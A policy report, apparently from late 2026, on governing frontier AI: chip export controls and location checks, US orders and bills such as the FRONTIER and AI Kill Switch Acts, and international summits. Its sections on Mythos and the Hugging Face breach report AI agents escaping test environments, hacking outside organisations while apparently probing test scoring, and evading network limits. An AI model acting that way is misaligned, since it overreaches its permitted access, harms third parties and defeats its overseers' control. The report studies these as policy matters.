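Identity checks on cloud customers would cover rented chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models with potential uses in cyber-attacks. It appears never to have finished the rule. The November 2026 rule requires overseas data centres to make somewhat similar checks, but mainly to find out whether Chinese companies own or control their customers. A criminal group or a reckless laboratory from an allied country could pass these checks.

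Location verification would let officials check remotely where chips are. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described a practical method in 2024. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored on the chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

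A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The weak point is the chip's secret key, because if someone extracted it, an accomplice in Singapore could answer on the chip's behalf. The check also fails if the owner disconnects the chip, although the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

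Governments can also require the owners of large clusters to report them. The United States gave up its reporting requirement when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Cluster reports would show where someone had assembled enough hardware for a frontier training run, which a list of individual sales might not. They would also be the most useful of these measures for overseeing domestic research, because they could apply to every owner, not only foreign ones.

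### The chip bills in the annual defence act

Congress did not pass a chip bill in 2025. The Gain AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy chips before manufacturers sold them to China, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and legislators removed it from that year's defence act.

Three other bills had better prospects by December 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, the AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. A ban in law would remove most of the doubt about whether BIS can regulate rented chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) aims to bring allied countries' export controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones.

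On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bills in the defence act. He was the last legislator whose approval was needed. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the agreement, citing unnamed sources, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the final text by early December, but it has passed a defence act every year for at least half a century, so the bills have a good chance of becoming law.

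### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In one place, 140,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, but smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. In December 2025, on the day President Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

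The estimate's wide range is an argument for a register. If BIS knew who owned each chip, it could count the missing ones instead of inferring their number from advertisements and court cases.

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly officials can act without such information. The company was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating it until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department maintains it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. By then a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive,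 Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had made the case a national issue.

An effective system would need to check both where chips are and who rents them. Location checks would help only if the chips had moved, so a data centre that keeps its chips in Malaysia and rents them to a company in Beijing would pass, and officials would have to examine its customers. Customer checks could miss a smuggler who takes chips to China and has no cloud customers.

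### Chinese models and Chinese chips

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, which used 2,048 H800 chips to train V3, the basis of its R1 model. The controls did not keep China from building very capable models.

DeepSeek used chips that a gap in the 2022 rule had allowed, so its example is weaker evidence about what strict controls can do. Its main training run needed only about 3 per cent of 10^26 FLOP, which a few thousand chips can supply. Larger runs, many simultaneous experiments and serving millions of users all require far more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but efficient training methods have reduced the effect.

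The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By that estimate, the 879,000 foreign chips that BIS later approved equalled more than four years of Huawei's production, and most of them were faster than Huawei's. But Huawei has been expanding production, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

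China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and would probably continue whatever the United States sold. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of sales, that American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Limits on manufacturing equipment, like those in the Match Act, would slow China's chip industry more than limits on finished chips would. If Huawei and its suppliers eventually overcome the equipment limits, the United States will have much less power over Chinese research.

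### Back doors, sovereignty and lost sales

When a chip reports its location, foreign buyers wonder what else it reports. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access) in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and its chief security officer argued that deliberately adding one would create a weakness that hackers could exploit. John Neuffer, head of the US Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Chip Security Act, arguing that its mechanisms were untested and might undermine trust in American products (SIA, 2026).

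This objection is strongest against a remote off switch. A location check needs only a signed reply, not access to the owner's data or control over the chip. Buyers would still have to trust that the manufacturer had added nothing more, though independent inspection of the design could help. Privacy is a small concern for a company with 10,000 chips in a warehouse, but a greater one if lawmakers extend the checks to gaming cards that people keep at home, such as the RTX 4090.

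Foreign governments may also resent American rules for data centres on their own territory. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. No international body decides whether such a country has done anything wrong, and its government has no vote on the rules. The United States could create the system quickly because it did not have to negotiate a treaty, but imposing rules without other countries' consent gives them a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

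China can also retaliate. On 17 November its government threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the new rule (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics, to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

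The controls led Nvidia to take a charge of $4.5 billion in early 2025, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the Chinese region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China. While chips are scarce, much of the loss is temporary, because Nvidia can use the same factory capacity to supply customers elsewhere. ASML could find lost sales harder to replace, since it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. The Dutch government would have to consider those lost sales before agreeing to match American controls.

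## American federal intervention without a licensing law, 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export licensing, until then mainly a control on chips, to two finished AI models. Their developer, Anthropic, responded by cutting off every customer, American and foreign. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any authority to license models. The administration would act on a particular model if it saw a threat to national security, but otherwise relied on voluntary cooperation and opposed industry-wide rules. By early December Congress had several bills before it but had passed none.

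### Mythos Preview and the breach of Hugging Face

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave selected firms access so that they could fix their products first. A criminal group or foreign government with a similar model might have used such flaws against banks and hospitals, so American officials had a concrete reason to see new models early.

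The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced on 5 May that several leading developers had agreed to give it access to their models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

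The breach of Hugging Face in July raised a different concern, because no person had ordered the attack. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

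On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent evaded its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

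Mythos Preview made officials more inclined to treat frontier models as national security assets that the government should examine early and keep from foreign rivals. The Hugging Face breach gave legislators an example of an American company losing control of its own agents, a failure that limits on foreign access could not have prevented.

### The June order on early access

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but called off the signing. He did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). EY adds that White House officials and the industry had worried about the effect on innovation. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June.

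Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security help run the programme.

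Suppose Acme, the imaginary developer, is finishing a new model. It may ask the government whether the model is covered. If the model is covered, Acme may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Operators of critical infrastructure could then use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers have anything similar. Acme can refuse to take part at any stage without penalty. The order gives officials no power to delay the model's release, even if they find the model alarming.

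President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their training runs and test results. The 2026 order gives officials access to the model itself, which is more useful, but only if the developer agrees. Its definition of a covered model also avoids a weakness of compute thresholds, because it can include a small model that is very good at hacking. But the definition covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also very good at hacking. Because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

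The order's section on models states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. This limits only what officials may do under that section. They kept their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a letter to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access.

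According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the order reportedly followed Amazon's warning to the administration about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that made Mythos 5 dangerous to national security. The White House worried that China might gain access.

The Commerce Department used what it calls an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, without a published rule. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal bases in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an export regulation, section 744.22(b), that allows individual notices where technology might reach foreign military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, who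 runs export licensing at the department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans. It cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

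For those 18 days the letter worked much like a licensing requirement for deployment. Anthropic could not lawfully offer the models to foreigners without permission, and it had no practical way to serve anyone else. But the requirement came after release and applied to only one company, so competitors could keep selling similar models. It set no published safety standard for Anthropic to meet. Anthropic could also keep training new models and let its American staff use the restricted ones.

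The letter's main advantage was speed, since a new licensing agency would need months to write its rules. But it also gave the department unusual discretion. Export law exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review, and Axios noted that Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist. Without a published standard, outsiders could not easily tell whether the company's poor relations with the administration had influenced the decision.

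The same method would probably fail against an open-weight model, because export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download.

Anthropic responded by asking for a law. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Calls for regulation and a slower pace

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.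 Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Evaluators inside a company could watch training and testing, where the year's escapes took place, but the company could remove evaluators it had admitted voluntarily. Companies would find it even harder to coordinate the pace of development without a government, because a developer that stayed out of an agreement would gain from the others' restraint, and competitors who agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law.

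Trump rejected new guardrails for AI. By 14 September he had written that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

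The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalties. A company that dismissed its auditor would not break federal law, but Illinois will be able to fine a developer that skips its audit.

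On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Only Congress could give such a body new powers to compel developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June. In a press release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's test environment.

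The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for reinforcement learning and other later training. Duties increase with the developer's size, measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

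The spending test covers some companies that New York's revenue test misses because they have rich investors but few sales. But a company that sold nothing would fall outside the federal category too. If it also never released its model, it would have to do little more than report incidents.

A large developer would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to lawfully develop a frontier model, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies. The fine for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The company would file details of its owners, offices and contacts, much as in New York, so this too would be a registration requirement rather than a licence. A large developer would also report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use and undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework.

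Very large developers would need a second kind of auditor, licensed by the Commerce Department. This auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, whereas the Illinois audit checks only compliance. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit a bad report first. The department could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or approved inadequate safeguards. Like other schemes for private regulators, this works only if officials can tell when an auditor is too lenient.

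The standard the auditor must apply is less convincing. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose forecasters expect a model to bring benefits worth $500 billion but see a 1 per cent chance that it will cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so the model could pass, although many people would find a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster intolerable. These figures are invented, and nobody can reliably estimate the real ones.

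The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and defend it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. Developers would still not need permission to begin a training run, so officials would have to recognise the danger in time to issue an order.

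The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that would have put frontier models under the Energy Department and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to a vote of Congress.

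### Objections to the FRONTIER Act and the November revision

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called it the strongest federal proposal to date but did not want state laws to lapse before their federal replacements were ready. Most of the bill's duties would begin at least a year after enactment, which could leave such a gap. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objected that the sponsors had dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. An employee could report an incident confidentially but might still lose their job. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry considered the auditing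 in the June draft too aggressive.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would displace only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, the bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the full text had not appeared by 26 November.

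### The AI Kill Switch Act and a proposed ban

The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, but would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

The bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). At the October 2026 transaction price for H100 chips, and the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, $100 million buys about

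($100 million ÷ $2.74) × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP,

or roughly half the FRONTIER threshold. As chips become cheaper, the same money will pay for a larger run. The revenue test is a more serious problem, because a new model has no sales from the previous year. It might therefore be exempt when officials know least about it, unless they treated it as a new version of an existing system.

The bill also excludes systems that a company does not offer to others and incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, because that breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act counts loss of control as an incident wherever it happens, even if nobody is hurt.

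| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Systems above $100 million in computing cost and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Department in charge | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days |
| Ordinary maximum fine | $1 million a day | $2 million a day |
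| Maximum fine for defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| Applies to escapes during testing | Yes, above the threshold | Apparently not |

Moran has a third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour to the Commerce Department but would not let officials stop a model. Whether the bill covered a model would depend on the model's abilities, and reportable incidents would include attempts to resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

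Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban some advanced AI development rather than supervise it. A ban would spare officials from weighing each model's benefits against its risks, but Congress would have to define the forbidden work in advance. The ban would also face McGinnis's 2010 objection that a country that stops alone leaves AI development to its rivals.

### Congress after the November elections

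In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought several AI bills could reach the House floor together in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and will take control in January.

Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then, but it was still in committee on 26 November. Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of these bills by early December. Those that do not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, is also drafting his own bill on testing and audits, and opposes any federal law that would stop states from going further.

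In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

Trump could still veto a bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

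## International bodies and summits, 2023–2026

Governments have discussed the risks of frontier models since 2023, and by December 2026 they had held four large AI summits, opened an AI treaty for signature and created two United Nations bodies on AI. Nearly all their promises are voluntary, and no official has gained the right to inspect a laboratory in another country. The United States, where most of the leading developers work, opposes giving any international body that right. China speaks in favour of world governance but has not publicly offered to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors.

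### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to identify shared risks and develop policies in response. Each government could choose its own policies, so it would be hard to show that one had broken its promise.

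At the summit, governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which summarises evidence but does not recommend policies. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that public institutes would test new models before and after release, but the agreement gave the institutes no legal right to access the models.

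In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, stating the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. This promise covers training as well as release, so it goes further than most laws now in force. But each company decides what is intolerable and assesses whether its own models reach that point.

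The companies kept the promise unevenly. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, and one of those, from xAI, was a draft. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google maintained that it had honoured its commitments, and no body existed to decide who was right. OpenAI showed the kind of restraint the commitments describe when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but again the company was the only judge of its own conduct.

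In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk and bring proposals to the next summit. China attended but did not sign. The next summit produced no common thresholds, which would have let outsiders compare companies against one standard.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted more of the programme to investment, jobs and public services. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, as Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The British government, by contrast, wanted more practical clarity about global governance and more attention to national security.

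The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had the widest support, with 88 countries and international organisations endorsing its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. The declaration is voluntary and deals mainly with access to AI, skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States could still endorse the declaration because it contained no such governance.

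### The G7 questionnaire and the network of institutes

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. A developer fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, protects its models and governs itself, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

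Suppose the imaginary developer Acme reports that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. A customer can compare this with a competitor's answer and might ask Acme for the results. But the OECD does not audit the answers, so the customer cannot tell from the report whether Acme ran the tests. Acme could also stop reporting without penalty.

Nine countries and the EU launched a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers carried out its first joint exercise on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results considerably. Any future treaty would need this kind of joint testing, because governments that measure the same model differently may disagree about whether it has crossed a limit.

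The members have since renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China is not a member. Membership gives no additional right to see a model.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan.

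A signature alone does not bind a country to the convention's duties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It had not met this condition at the start of 2026, and the United States has not ratified it.

Even in force, the convention would do little to control frontier research:

- A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is outside its scope altogether.
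- It does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Governments must address the risks from private companies, but they may choose to do so through measures other than the convention's own principles and duties.

The exception for testing matters more after the agent escapes of 2026. An agent that breaks into another company's computers could expose private data, so a government could reasonably treat such a test as covered by the convention. But the duty would fall on the state where the developer works, and most of that year's escapes began at American companies. Parties would report to one another at a regular conference, and the convention provides for no international inspectors.

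### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the Security Council

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. It covers only non-military AI, and its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

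The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel's members warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's Future of Life Institute statement, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, encouraged experts from frontier developers to engage with the panel. The panel needs their help because its members have no right to demand a model, a test record or an interview.

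The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants exchange views, which the chairs summarise, but they do not vote on binding rules.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state. If it found that AI research threatened international peace, it could in principle order governments to control that research. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto such an order. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

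On 23 September 2026, the Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's statement. These requests are less ambitious than the licensing Altman proposed to the US Senate in 2023. The Council appears to have adopted no resolution in response.

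### The September 2026 call for control

Two days before that meeting, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed it, as did leaders or senior officials of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not listed among the backers, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), which counted 22 leaders.

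The signatories wanted developers to accept mandatory tests before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

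One threshold for such an institution might be a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. If a developer reported that its new model could do this, the institution might verify the result and convene a meeting. The call does not propose giving the institution power to stop the developer from training the next model. It also defines no thresholds, and the signatories promised only to explore the idea.

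President Trump rejected the approach the next day. He told the General Assembly that the United States opposed any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

The signatories could do some of what they asked for without him. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to bar companies from its market if they did not meet basic safety requirements. If twenty countries did this together, the excluded companies would lose a large market. But those countries would have to give up products that their own businesses use, and an American company could continue training at home. None of the largest frontier developers is based in a signatory country, so the signatories have little direct authority over the research that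 worries them.

### The Paris Call

France organised its own declaration seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants on 9 November, most of them by video, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Early reports named only six of these states, and the declaration remains open to others, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti!* (2026).

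OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. The American government did not, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

The developers' clearest promise is to build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Many laws do not cover those stages. They also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed to share information about incidents and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

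Participants also promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. This currently adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because no American federal authority sets binding safety standards for frontier models. The French research group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it has no shared limits on risk. Ministers meeting in Seoul two and a half years earlier had promised to work on such limits.

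| Text | United States | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Identify shared risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Work on common risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Wider access to AI and its benefits |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Explore a verification body |
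| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Shutdown mechanisms, shared evaluation and incident reports |

The 2023 and New Delhi texts are the only ones that the two most important governments both signed, and those texts required very little of them. This suggests, but does not prove, that governments refuse texts that require more, since a refusal can have other causes, such as who hosted the meeting.

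### China's proposed organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with its headquarters provisionally in that city. It would promote joint research, help poorer countries use AI, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. The Chinese government's outline did not include inspectors or any power to license or stop a project.

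The proposal seems to be aimed mostly at countries that use AI but do not train frontier models. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) say that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the July 2026 conference. Such partners might join a Chinese-led organisation and adopt its standards, but they could not make rules for American developers, and nothing in the outline suggests they could make rules for Chinese ones.

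### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi set up new channels for dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much these channels would achieve.

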